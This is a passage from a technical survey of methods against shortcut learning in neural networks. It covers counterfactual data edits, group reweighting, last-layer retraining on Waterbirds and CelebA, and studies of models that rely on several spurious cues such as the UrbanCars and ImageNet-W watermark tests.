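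They therefore propose *targeted* edits, which randomise the spurious features of an environment and preserve the useful ones. Having too few environments is a problem for ordinary training as well as for IRM. They show that, in a linear model, ordinary training generalises poorly when there are fewer training environments than features that vary between environments. Randomising the spurious features leaves fewer to rule out using the training environments. The table compares targeted edits with the best alternative on data from new cameras, hospitals and microphones.

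| Dataset | Targeted edit | Best alternative | Targeted edit's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (camera traps) | Paste the animal onto a background from a camera that also recorded its species | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue) | Randomly vary the colours of the stain | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| BirdCalls (recordings) | Paste the call onto a recording from the same region and vary the microphone settings | 31.8% | 37.8% |

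The gain is largest on Camelyon17, where the researchers could identify the spurious feature precisely and change it without altering the cells. The edit for camera traps is less complete because if a camera has recorded only elephants, its background still appears only behind elephants, and the network can still use it as a cue.

### Edited text

In text, it is hard to change only the cue. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) changed the core feature instead. People edited each text just enough to change its correct label. The altered words should then be the core feature, and all the unedited words appear with both labels. The result is called *counterfactually augmented data*.

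For natural language inference, editors changed either the premise or the hypothesis. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 69% on SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, and 44% after retraining on both the original and edited examples. The drop is expected if the edits work, because a hypothesis that appears with two premises and two labels is little help by itself in predicting the label.

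A classifier that saw both sentences also did better on edited premises when its training set included edited examples. It scored 64.6% after training on 8,300 original and edited examples, compared with 44.6% after training on 8,300 ordinary examples and 54.3% after training on 500,000. On ordinary test examples, it scored lower with the mixed set (73.5%) than with the ordinary set of the same size (77.8%).

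These edited test examples came from the same process as the training edits, so the test favours models trained on those edits. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested models on other datasets. Adding edited examples helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made models less robust to challenging examples.

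One explanation, from Joshi and He (2021) in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, is that editors may change only some of the features that determine the label. For example, if a premise mentions two children eating pizza and the hypothesis is that two children are eating something, an editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking", or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the label flips while the number stays the same, so the model can learn to ignore the number as if it were a spurious cue.

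They analysed a linear model of this problem in which the core features and the cue are equally strong. When the edits change core features that carry a quarter of the core signal, the mean squared difference between the model's output and the ideal output is 0.30 on data where the cue is uninformative. Without any edits it is 0.17, so the incomplete edits increase this error.

The same thing happened with real sentences. Joshi and He sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. The model trained on examples where editors had inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions but only 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. The model trained on ordinary examples scored 69.3% on the negation edits. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the training set covered more types of edit, with the number of examples fixed. The stronger model also had less to gain from edited data. In one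 comparison on MNLI, edited data raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

Edits can also strengthen a shortcut. Inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, so negation predicted contradiction more strongly in the edited data than in the original. On MNLI examples where the hypothesis contains a negation but doesn't contradict the premise, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary training data to 55.7% with edited data.

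More varied edits should help if narrow ones are the problem. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a language model rewrote film reviews more freely than human editors had. Classifiers trained with these rewrites outperformed those trained with the human edits on most tests from other sources.

### Constraints from a few pairs

A few edited inputs can be enough if they are used to constrain the model directly instead of being added to the training data. In *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose *noisy counterfactual matching*, which constrains the model using pairs of inputs that should get the same prediction. They prove that certain counterfactual pairs have this property.

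A linear model shows why training on altered copies can work with little data. If the model gives an input x and its altered copy x̃ the same output, then w · (x − x̃) = 0, so the weights w have no component along x − x̃. For example, suppose the second coordinate is the cue. The pair (1, 2) and (1, −2) differs by (0, 4), which forces the cue's weight to zero however many training examples favour the cue.

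Exact constraints are too strict when the pairs are noisy. Suppose the edits in two pairs also change the core feature slightly, so that the differences are (0.1, 4) and (−0.1, 4). Only zero weights satisfy both constraints, so the model learns nothing. A practical method has to tolerate small violations or enforce agreement only along the direction the differences share, which here is the cue. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) also needs only a small set of pairs, and uses them to correct the gradient during training.

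### Penalising sensitivity to the cue

Researchers can also alter the internal features. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, do this without knowing the cue:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, turns each image into a short list of numbers. Its training encourages each number to represent a separate factor, such as colour.
2. For each number zⱼ, the method computes the absolute correlation vⱼ with the label. It treats a high correlation as the sign of a shortcut.
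3. It adds random noise to each zⱼ in proportion to vⱼ, then trains the classifier with the general loss, using the noisy list as the altered copy.

They prove that training with noise of a small size α is approximately ordinary training plus a penalty on each number zⱼ, weighted by α²vⱼ². The main part of the penalty is the squared derivative of the classifier's outputs with respect to zⱼ. The table of these derivatives is called the *Jacobian*, so this is a Jacobian penalty concentrated on the suspected cues. In a linear model, the derivatives are the weights, so the penalty shrinks the weights on the suspected cues most.

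On a version of Colored MNIST where colour matched the label in every training example, ordinary training scored 0% once the colours were reversed, and Pal and colleagues' method scored 70.3%. No training example contradicted the colour rule, so the result depends on the assumption in step 2. That assumption suits this dataset, because the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time and its shape is spread over several numbers. If the core feature were represented by a single number that predicted the label perfectly, the method would add the most noise to that feature.

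The method also depends on the autoencoder separating the factors. When it did not, accuracy on reversed colours fell to about 10%. On Waterbirds with no exceptions in the training set, worst-group accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 23.9% for ordinary training, and both are worse than guessing. The researchers attribute the method's low score to the difficulty of isolating a whole background in a few numbers. With features from a pretrained network and the usual exceptions, the method reached 87.3%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. On Camelyon17 it scored 83.3%, below the 90.5% that Gao and colleagues got by varying the stain, though the two experiments may differ in other ways.

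### Averaging over edits at test time

The method in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, which needs no retraining, rewrites each input once for every value of the cue and averages the model's predictions:

f_w(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) M(τ(x, s))

Here τ(x, s) is the text x rewritten so that the cue has the value s, M is the probability the model gives to the label, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. Two biographies that differ only in the person's gender have the same rewrites, so they get the same average as long as the weights do not depend on the original gender.

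The best predictor that ignores the cue has exactly this form. The proof assumes that the label produces the relevant content C of the text, that the cue S is merely correlated with the label, and that only this correlation changes at test time. The best predictor whose error stays the same under any such change is P(Y = 1 | C). By the law of total probability,

P(Y = 1 | C) = Σₛ P(S = s | C) P(Y = 1 | C, S = s)

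If the model has learned the training distribution exactly, its prediction for the rewrite with cue value s is P(Y = 1 | C, S = s). The right weight for that rewrite is P(S = s | C), the share of training texts with content C in which the cue had value s.

The trained model is not enough to determine this share. Suppose a model has to tell paralegals from attorneys, and it gives "paralegal" a probability of 90% for the female version of a biography and 10% for the male version. If 90% of the paralegals and 10% of the attorneys in the training set were women, the two versions should get equal weight, and the best answer is 50%. If 99% of the paralegals and 55% of the attorneys were women, changing the gender shifts the model's odds by the same factor of 81, but the female version should get a weight of 92%, and the best answer is 83%. Unlabelled test biographies cannot be used to tell which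 case applies if gender is unrelated to occupation in them, because they would look the same in both.

Equal weights avoid the problem but can give wrong probabilities. In the second training set, for example, they give 50% instead of 83%. They still rank inputs in the same order as the best predictor, because under these assumptions each cue value shifts the model's log-odds by a constant. Another option is to weight each rewrite by the language model's probability for its text. This gives the right weights if those probabilities match the training distribution and the rewrites differ in probability only because of the cue, not because one is worded more clumsily.

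The researchers tested this on six language models that judged whether a solution to a mathematical problem was correct. Each solution came with a user's opinion. In the training data, that opinion was "incorrect" for 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. The test data reversed these percentages. The table shows the average AUC.

| Method | Model trained on the whole text | Model trained on the label only |
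|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.077 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.700 | 0.676 |
| Average, weights from text probabilities | 0.745 | 0.654 |
| No edits, after training on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.791 |

Weights from text probabilities helped only when the model had learned to predict the texts as well as the labels, because those probabilities should then reflect the training data. In theory, equal weights should already give the best possible AUC, so the fact that other weights improved on them shows that the theory's assumptions evidently hold only roughly. For models trained on the label only, averaging also performed much worse than balanced training. Averaging can cancel the effect of the opinion, but the model probably never learned to judge the mathematics, since it could predict most of the answers from the opinion during training.

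When the opinions in the test data followed the training pattern, models trained on the whole text scored 0.961 without edits and 0.700 with equal weights. The model's own predictions still depend on the opinion, so anyone who uses it without the averaging will get predictions that rely on the shortcut.

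## Reweighting groups and retraining the last layer

Waterbirds contains 240 training pictures in which the background points to the wrong kind of bird. Researchers can increase the influence of these pictures on training instead of editing others to make more of them. Methods that do this are the usual baselines for invariance training. One of the most successful retrains only the last layer, which also helps to locate the shortcut within the network.

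### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test *group distributionally robust optimisation* (GroupDRO). It replaces the average loss over all examples with the average loss in whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), summing over the n_g training examples in group g

Every training example therefore needs a group label, though test examples do not. Training on only the worst group at each step can be unstable, so GroupDRO gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

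1. Draw a training example and multiply its group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that example and η is a small constant.
2. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Update the network with the example's gradient multiplied by its group's weight.

With η = 0.01, a loss of 2 multiplies a group's weight by 1.02 and a loss of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.001, so weight gradually builds up on groups with high losses.

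Minimising the larger of two errors did not help in the earlier regression example, because the cue predicted the target well in both environments. It is more likely to help on Waterbirds, where two groups contain only birds on the unusual background.

But GroupDRO has nothing to improve if the network memorises the rare groups, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group. With standard settings, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where ordinary training also scored 41.1%. A much stronger L2 penalty, which kept the network from fitting every example, raised GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy to 84.6% and 86.7%. Ordinary training scored only 21.3% and 37.8% with the same penalty, because minimising the average loss favours the common groups when the network can't fit every example.

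Small groups also generalise worse. With the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest Waterbirds group (waterbirds on land), and 1.0 point lower for the largest (landbirds on land). Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's number of training examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings raised it to 91.4%.

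### Using fewer labels

*Just Train Twice* needs no group labels for the training examples. It trains an ordinary network for a limited time, collects the training examples that the network gets wrong, and trains a new network on data in which those examples appear many times. The new network's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA.

The collected examples included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but more than half of the examples were waterbirds on water, where the background correctly predicts the class. The first network probably misclassified these because waterbirds are the rarer class. Leaving the waterbirds on water out of the collected set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so part of the method's gain comes from balancing the classes.

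Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested balancing by itself in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. One can balance the classes or the groups, either by discarding examples from the larger ones (subsampling) or by drawing examples from the smaller ones more often (reweighting). They tried 50 random settings for each method. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

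| Method | Group labels on training data? | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Subsampling classes | No | 82.4% | 79.9% |
| Reweighting classes | No | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% |

Group subsampling keeps 56 pictures from each Waterbirds group, 224 in all. It discards 95% of the training set but still does at least as well as GroupDRO. A possible explanation is that shortcuts persist because a network can easily memorise a few exceptions, whereas half of the remaining pictures are exceptions. Reweighting keeps all the pictures, but Idrissi and colleagues found that it works well only if training stops at the right time. GroupDRO did clearly better on MNLI, scoring 78.0% against 69.6% for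 the next best method.

Every method in the table used group labels on the validation data, the held-out examples that researchers use to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. *Just Train Twice* reports the same problem. Its method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 62.5% when tuned for average accuracy. With only 119 labelled validation pictures, the method still reached 86.9%, but with about 60 it reached 76.0%.

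### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether a network that relies on the background has also learned about birds. They trained a network on their own version of Waterbirds and tested it on ordinary test pictures and on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. A second network, whose training set had no exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background, scored 38.4% and 94%. On grey, both networks came close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey pictures, so they could recognise the birds well when the background wasn't misleading.

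This led to *deep feature reweighting* (DFR):

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and discard that layer.
3. Take held-out data with group labels and draw the same number of examples from each group, so that the cue no longer predicts the label.
4. Compute the frozen network's features for these examples and fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
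5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. This is close to GroupDRO's 91.4% and 88.9%, although DFR uses group labels only on the validation data. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by about four points on both datasets, as expected when a network stops relying on a cue that is usually right.

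Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to compare what different methods had learned. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with GroupDRO. Refitting both last layers on balanced data changed these to 91.1% and 90%. Across six image and text datasets, no method designed for rare groups beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after this step. So GroupDRO's advantage seems to come mostly from how it weights features in the last layer, rather than from learning better features.

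### When the last layer is not the problem

A shortcut can result from a fault in the last layer or in the representation. The earlier two-weight example shows the difference. The core feature x₁ has size 1 and the cue x₂ has size 2, with the cue flipped in the exceptions. If the representation contains x₁ and x₂ separately, a last layer with weights (1, 0) classifies everything correctly. If it contains only the sum x₁ + 2x₂, positive examples have the value 5 when the cue is right and −3 when it is wrong. For negative examples, the corresponding values are −5 and 3. In increasing order, the values −5, −3, 3 and 5 belong to negative, positive, negative and positive examples, so no single threshold separates the classes. Balanced data would not help unless training also changed the earlier layers.

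Kirichenko and colleagues found both cases in networks trained from scratch. They reused Shah and colleagues' stacked pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 as the cue, and varied the second picture, which showed the core feature. When the 0 or 1 always matched the label, the networks got every example in the worst group wrong. Training a new last layer largely fixed this when the second picture was a handwritten 7 or 9, or a coat or dress, but not when it was a car or truck, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment. But if the digit was wrong in just 1% of the training examples, networks with a new last layer could recognise even the cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained without digits.

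Retraining the last layer also had a limited effect on the preference for texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained network on images whose original textures had been replaced. On the 2019 test with mixed shapes and textures, this raised the share of shape answers from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%. The test has the scoring problems that Kim and colleagues describe, but the comparison suggests the earlier layers matter too.

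Pretraining may explain much of DFR's success on Waterbirds. The networks had already learned from ImageNet's photographs, so they may not have needed the few exceptions in Waterbirds to learn what birds look like. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining and architecture strongly affected how well a retrained last layer performed. A more recent network, ConvNeXt, reached a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA with ordinary training followed by DFR. Good features did not require strong regularisation, which GroupDRO depends on.

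### What happens to the cue inside the network

DFR can reduce the weight given to the cue but leaves the cue in the frozen features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that networks remained susceptible to spurious correlations even when DFR improved performance on the worst group.

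The same researchers then examined individual neurons. For *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), they made a heatmap of the image regions that each neuron in the representation responds to, and kept only the strongest regions. A neuron's *spurious score* is the share of these regions that falls on the cue, averaged over images:

sᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ (area of bᵢⱼ that lies inside mⱼ) / (area of bᵢⱼ)

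Here bᵢⱼ is the region that neuron i responds to in image j, and mⱼ is the region that contains the cue.

Besides Waterbirds, they used photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. Coloured patches appear in 47% of the benign training photographs and none of the malignant ones. To test for the shortcut, they inserted coloured patches into malignant photographs. They compared convolutional networks with *vision transformers*, which divide an image into squares and let information pass between any two of them. The table shows the effect of DFR on one network of each type.

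| Network and data | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Mean spurious score, before | Mean spurious score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, skin lesions | 16% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On skin lesions, DFR set 80% of ResNet-18's last-layer weights and 89% of the transformer's to zero, but the remaining neurons still focused on the cue about as much as before. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR recombines neurons rather than removing what the network has learned about the cue.

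The predictions may no longer depend on the cue even if the score is unchanged, because the last layer can cancel the cue out. For example, if x₂ is the cue, and one neuron computes x₁ + 2x₂ while another computes x₂, subtracting twice the second from the first leaves only x₁. This cancellation could fail with a new kind of patch or background that affects the two neurons in a different ratio.

Switching off the neurons most focused on the cue, those with a spurious score above 0.7, raised ResNet-18's accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch only from 37% to 40%. PruSC, a method that removes connections throughout the network, raised it to 73% and lowered the mean spurious score to 0.18. DFR reached almost the same accuracy with a mean score of 0.39, so worst-group accuracy alone does not show how much of the cue a network still encodes.

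Networks use some connections for both the intended feature and the shortcut. When Le and colleagues removed the connections that seemed to encode the patch, the network became about equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch, but its accuracy on those without one fell from 57% to about 49%. In transformers, neurons devoted to the patch were harder to find, and some attention heads, which pass information between image regions, linked the lesion with the patch.

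### A comparison with very few exceptions

Many real datasets have even fewer exceptions than Waterbirds. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods with only eight training pictures and two validation pictures in each rare group. Besides GroupDRO and DFR, they tested three methods that use explanations of the network's behaviour:

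- **P-ClArC** finds a direction in the internal features that separates pictures with and without the cue, and removes the variation along it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same kind of direction, but retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to changes along it.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** edits each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher, meant to be a human expert, then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the edit must have altered a cue, so the edited picture joins the training set with its original label. CFKD discards the other edits.

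CFKD trains a network on counterfactual edits. Nobody has to name the cue, because the network's mistakes reveal it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same procedure with a newer image editor.

Delzer and Bender used five datasets. In Squares, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background. Two others involve recognising smiles, with a watermark's opacity as the cue, and recognising blond hair, with gender as the cue. In Camelyon17, the cue is the colour of the tissue stain. In Follicles, the task is to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the cue is their size. All but Follicles came in two versions: a symmetric one, where the cue matches the label in 98% of each class, and an asymmetric one, where only one class has such an imbalance. The table shows the average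 of the four groups' accuracies for six of the nine resulting cases.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | GroupDRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
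| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD had the highest score in six of the nine cases. It did not help at all on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not work out why, because judging edited tissue images takes expert knowledge.

The comparison favours CFKD in some ways. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD had information the other methods lacked. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD. GroupDRO started from a network that had already learned the shortcut, although researchers normally use it from the start of training. DFR had to reuse 32 training pictures, most of which the network had already memorised, so little error was left to correct. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 pictures and the network still got some of them wrong,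 DFR came second.

On Squares, the uncorrected network seemed to ignore the square's brightness completely, and DFR barely helped. CFKD also retrained only the last layer, but it reached 94.5%. The frozen features must therefore have contained the square's brightness, and DFR fell short because it lacked new examples. This counts against Delzer and Bender's suggestion that retraining the last layer may not be enough for such simple features.

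### Choosing a model with two examples per group

With two validation pictures in a rare group, the measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single picture changes the average over the four groups by 12.5 points. A network that classifies 30% of a rare group's pictures correctly has a 9% chance of getting both validation pictures right. If a researcher tries 50 such networks and their errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one will appear perfect on that group.

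Choosing settings by validation accuracy is least reliable for methods with many settings. On the asymmetric version of the blond hair task, P-ClArC had the highest validation accuracy when it removed the cue after the first layer, but the highest test accuracy when it removed the cue after the sixth. RR-ClArC was even more sensitive to its settings. GroupDRO and DFR had few settings to choose between, so luck in choosing them mattered less. CFKD stops training based on how often the teacher agrees that an edit changed the correct label, so it needs no group labels.

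Inferring the missing labels is not yet a reliable alternative. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy, which groups pictures by the similarity of their saliency maps. SpRAy identified background brightness in Squares almost perfectly, but it could not separate pictures by gender in the blond hair task. In the symmetric smiling task, only 20% of the pictures it assigned to one of the rare groups had the right cue label.

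## Several shortcuts at once

Researchers have tested most of these methods on datasets with one spurious cue, such as the background in Waterbirds. Real photographs usually contain several, so a network that stops using one cue can still rely on the others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, argue that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut often increases its reliance on another.

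### UrbanCars

To study this under controlled conditions, Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars. Each picture has a car in the middle, a background, and a smaller object to the right of the car. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as pickups and vans. The background is either urban (an alley or a crosswalk, for example) or rural (a forest road). The smaller object is either something from a city street, such as a stop sign, or a farm animal. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car's category in 95% of the pictures, independently of each other.

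Of the 4,000 training pictures of each type of car, about 3,610 have both usual cues, 190 have only an unusual background, 190 have only an unusual object, and 10 have both. Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the last kind, so it can't show what happens to each cue separately. Li and colleagues therefore start from the average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, and report how far accuracy falls below it in three cases:

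- The **background gap** is the change when only the background is unusual.
- The **object gap** is the change when only the object is unusual.
- The **combined gap** is the change when both are unusual.

With ordinary training, a standard network averaged 97.6% accuracy. Its accuracy was about 82% with an unusual background and 86% with an unusual object, but only 28% with both. The network was usually correct as long as one cue still matched the right answer, so testing either cue alone would greatly understate how much it relied on the two together.

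### Which methods widened which gap

The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for some of the methods Li and colleagues tested. "One pass" and "two passes" refer to how long the first network trained before the method used that network's mistakes.

| Method | Average accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
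| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Just Train Twice, one pass | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, two passes | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, one pass | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, two passes | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
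| Last-layer ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When given labels for only one cue, GroupDRO narrowed that cue's gap but more than doubled the other cue's gap. Deep feature reweighting showed the same pattern more weakly. Labels for both cues avoided the problem but lowered average accuracy. Group subsampling lowered it the most, to 71.1%. The smallest groups have ten pictures each, so subsampling keeps only about 80 in all.

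The results of Just Train Twice and EIIL depended on how long the first network trained. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The network's mistakes are therefore a better guide to the background after one pass and to the object after two. In each case, the method widened the gap for the other cue.

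The combined gap narrowed in every row except CutMix, a general-purpose method that pastes part of one training picture into another. So the other methods made the networks more robust when both cues failed, even where they widened one of the single-cue gaps.

### The watermark in ImageNet

The second test uses a cue that was already in ImageNet. Many of the training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, usually naming a carton factory or a contact person there, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, to every validation picture. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

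The carton shortcut probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy. The average probability the network gave to "carton" rose by 7.6 percentage points, much less than the 26.7 points of lost accuracy, so the watermark must also have disturbed the network in other ways, perhaps by covering part of the object. The wording of the watermark also mattered, since watermarks with other text, in Chinese and four other languages, lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 12.3 points.

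Larger models trained on more data relied on the watermark less, but all of them still used it. Versions of CLIP not trained on ImageNet lost up to five points overall and still scored 12 to 16 points higher on cartons with a watermark. Li and colleagues found similar watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some of these versions.

They also tested whether training a model against one ImageNet cue makes it rely more on another. When they retrained the last layer on pictures with altered textures, the accuracy gain on cartons from adding the watermark grew from 30 points to 36. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so this is a difference of three pictures. Most of the other increases were smaller in relative terms. The evidence from UrbanCars is much stronger.

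### One last layer for each kind of edit

Li and colleagues suggest that edits targeting different cues can interfere with each other. For example, changing a picture's texture can make a watermark stand out more. Their *last-layer ensemble* therefore trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit, and one for unedited pictures, all on the same internal features. Another small classifier learns to recognise the kind of edit. For a new picture, the method weights the last layers' predictions by this classifier's output.

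On UrbanCars, this nearly closed all three gaps. On ImageNet, it cut the loss from watermarks from 25.4 points to 6.2 and also reduced reliance on texture and background. A single last layer trained on all the edits did almost as well on watermarks, with a loss of 6.7 points, but it did worse on backgrounds. Averaging the last layers without the extra classifier left a loss of 17.8 points.

The method needs an edit for every cue, so someone has to know the cues in advance. It also differs from invariance training, because the network detects that a cue has changed and switches to another rule, instead of using one rule that ignores the cue.

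### Adding up the evidence

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains why removing one shortcut can lower accuracy on a group of pictures, and the explanation can be worked through with odds. In the paper's model, a core feature and several cues each agree with the label with a fixed probability, independently of one another given the label. A feature that agrees 75% of the time gives odds of 3 to 1. With unlimited data, logistic regression multiplies the odds of all the features that point to a label and divides by the odds of those that point away from it. It gets an example right when the resulting odds for the correct label are above 1.

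Suppose the core feature gives odds of 3 to 1, cue A 9 to 1 and cue B 4 to 1. A cue is *covered* if the training edits vary it at random, which makes it uninformative, with odds of 1 to 1. *Coverage* is the share of spurious cues in the data that are covered. The table shows the odds for the correct label when the core feature is right.

| Cues that point to the wrong label | Nothing covered | A covered | B covered | Both covered |
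|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 108 | 12 | 27 | 3 |
| Only A | 1.33 | 12 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Only B | 6.75 | 0.75 | 27 | 3 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 3 |

When only B is wrong, the odds are 3 × 9 / 4 = 6.75, so the model answers correctly, but only because A outweighs B. Covering A removes the factor of 9 and leaves odds of 3/4, so the model now gets this group wrong. The worst odds in the table improve from 1/12 to 3/4, which is still too low for a correct answer, so covering A alone raises the number of groups the model gets wrong from one to two. With both cues covered, it gets every group right.

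In general, let s be the logarithm of a feature's odds. The log-odds for the correct label are

s_core + Σ s (uncovered cues that agree with the label) − Σ s (uncovered cues that disagree)

Alavi derives three consequences:

- Worst-group accuracy never falls as coverage grows. In the worst group, every uncovered cue is wrong, so covering another one can only help.
- A single group can get worse. It flips from right to wrong when its odds are above 1 but no greater than those of the cue that the edits remove, as 6.75 is no greater than 9.
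- Full coverage is unnecessary once the core feature outweighs all the remaining cues together. If B were worth only 2 to 1, covering A would be enough, because the worst odds would be 3/2.

The same rule holds for the maximum-margin classifier when every feature that the edits don't vary predicts the label perfectly in the training data. Each feature's contribution is then measured by the square of its size rather than by its log-odds, as in the earlier two-weight example.

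In this model, robustness reduces accuracy on data like the training data. With neither cue covered, the model follows the majority of the three features and is right 91.5% of the time. With both cues covered, it is right 75% of the time, the same as the core feature alone.

Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, give another reason why it may be unnecessary to cover everything. Their example is a photograph of the retina with many recorded facts about the patient and the camera. Only facts that directly affect the picture and are correlated with the disease can create a shortcut. Camera quality may meet both conditions. High sugar intake can cause the disease, but it probably doesn't change the picture in any other way. Zheng and Makar use statistical tests to drop the irrelevant facts, then reweight the data so that the remaining ones no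 longer predict the disease. This shortens the list of possible shortcuts, but unlike Alavi's result, it doesn't allow any real shortcut to remain.

### Tests with two, four and eight cues

Alavi tested the rule on a version of Waterbirds with two cues, the usual background and a "PHOTOSTOCK" watermark that matched the label in 90% of the training pictures. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% with neither covered to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered, and 98.2% with both covered.

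These figures also support a more specific prediction, that once the edits cover the background, a misleading background should not affect accuracy. Accuracy was almost the same in the worst group (93.4%) as in the group where only the watermark was misleading (93.5%).

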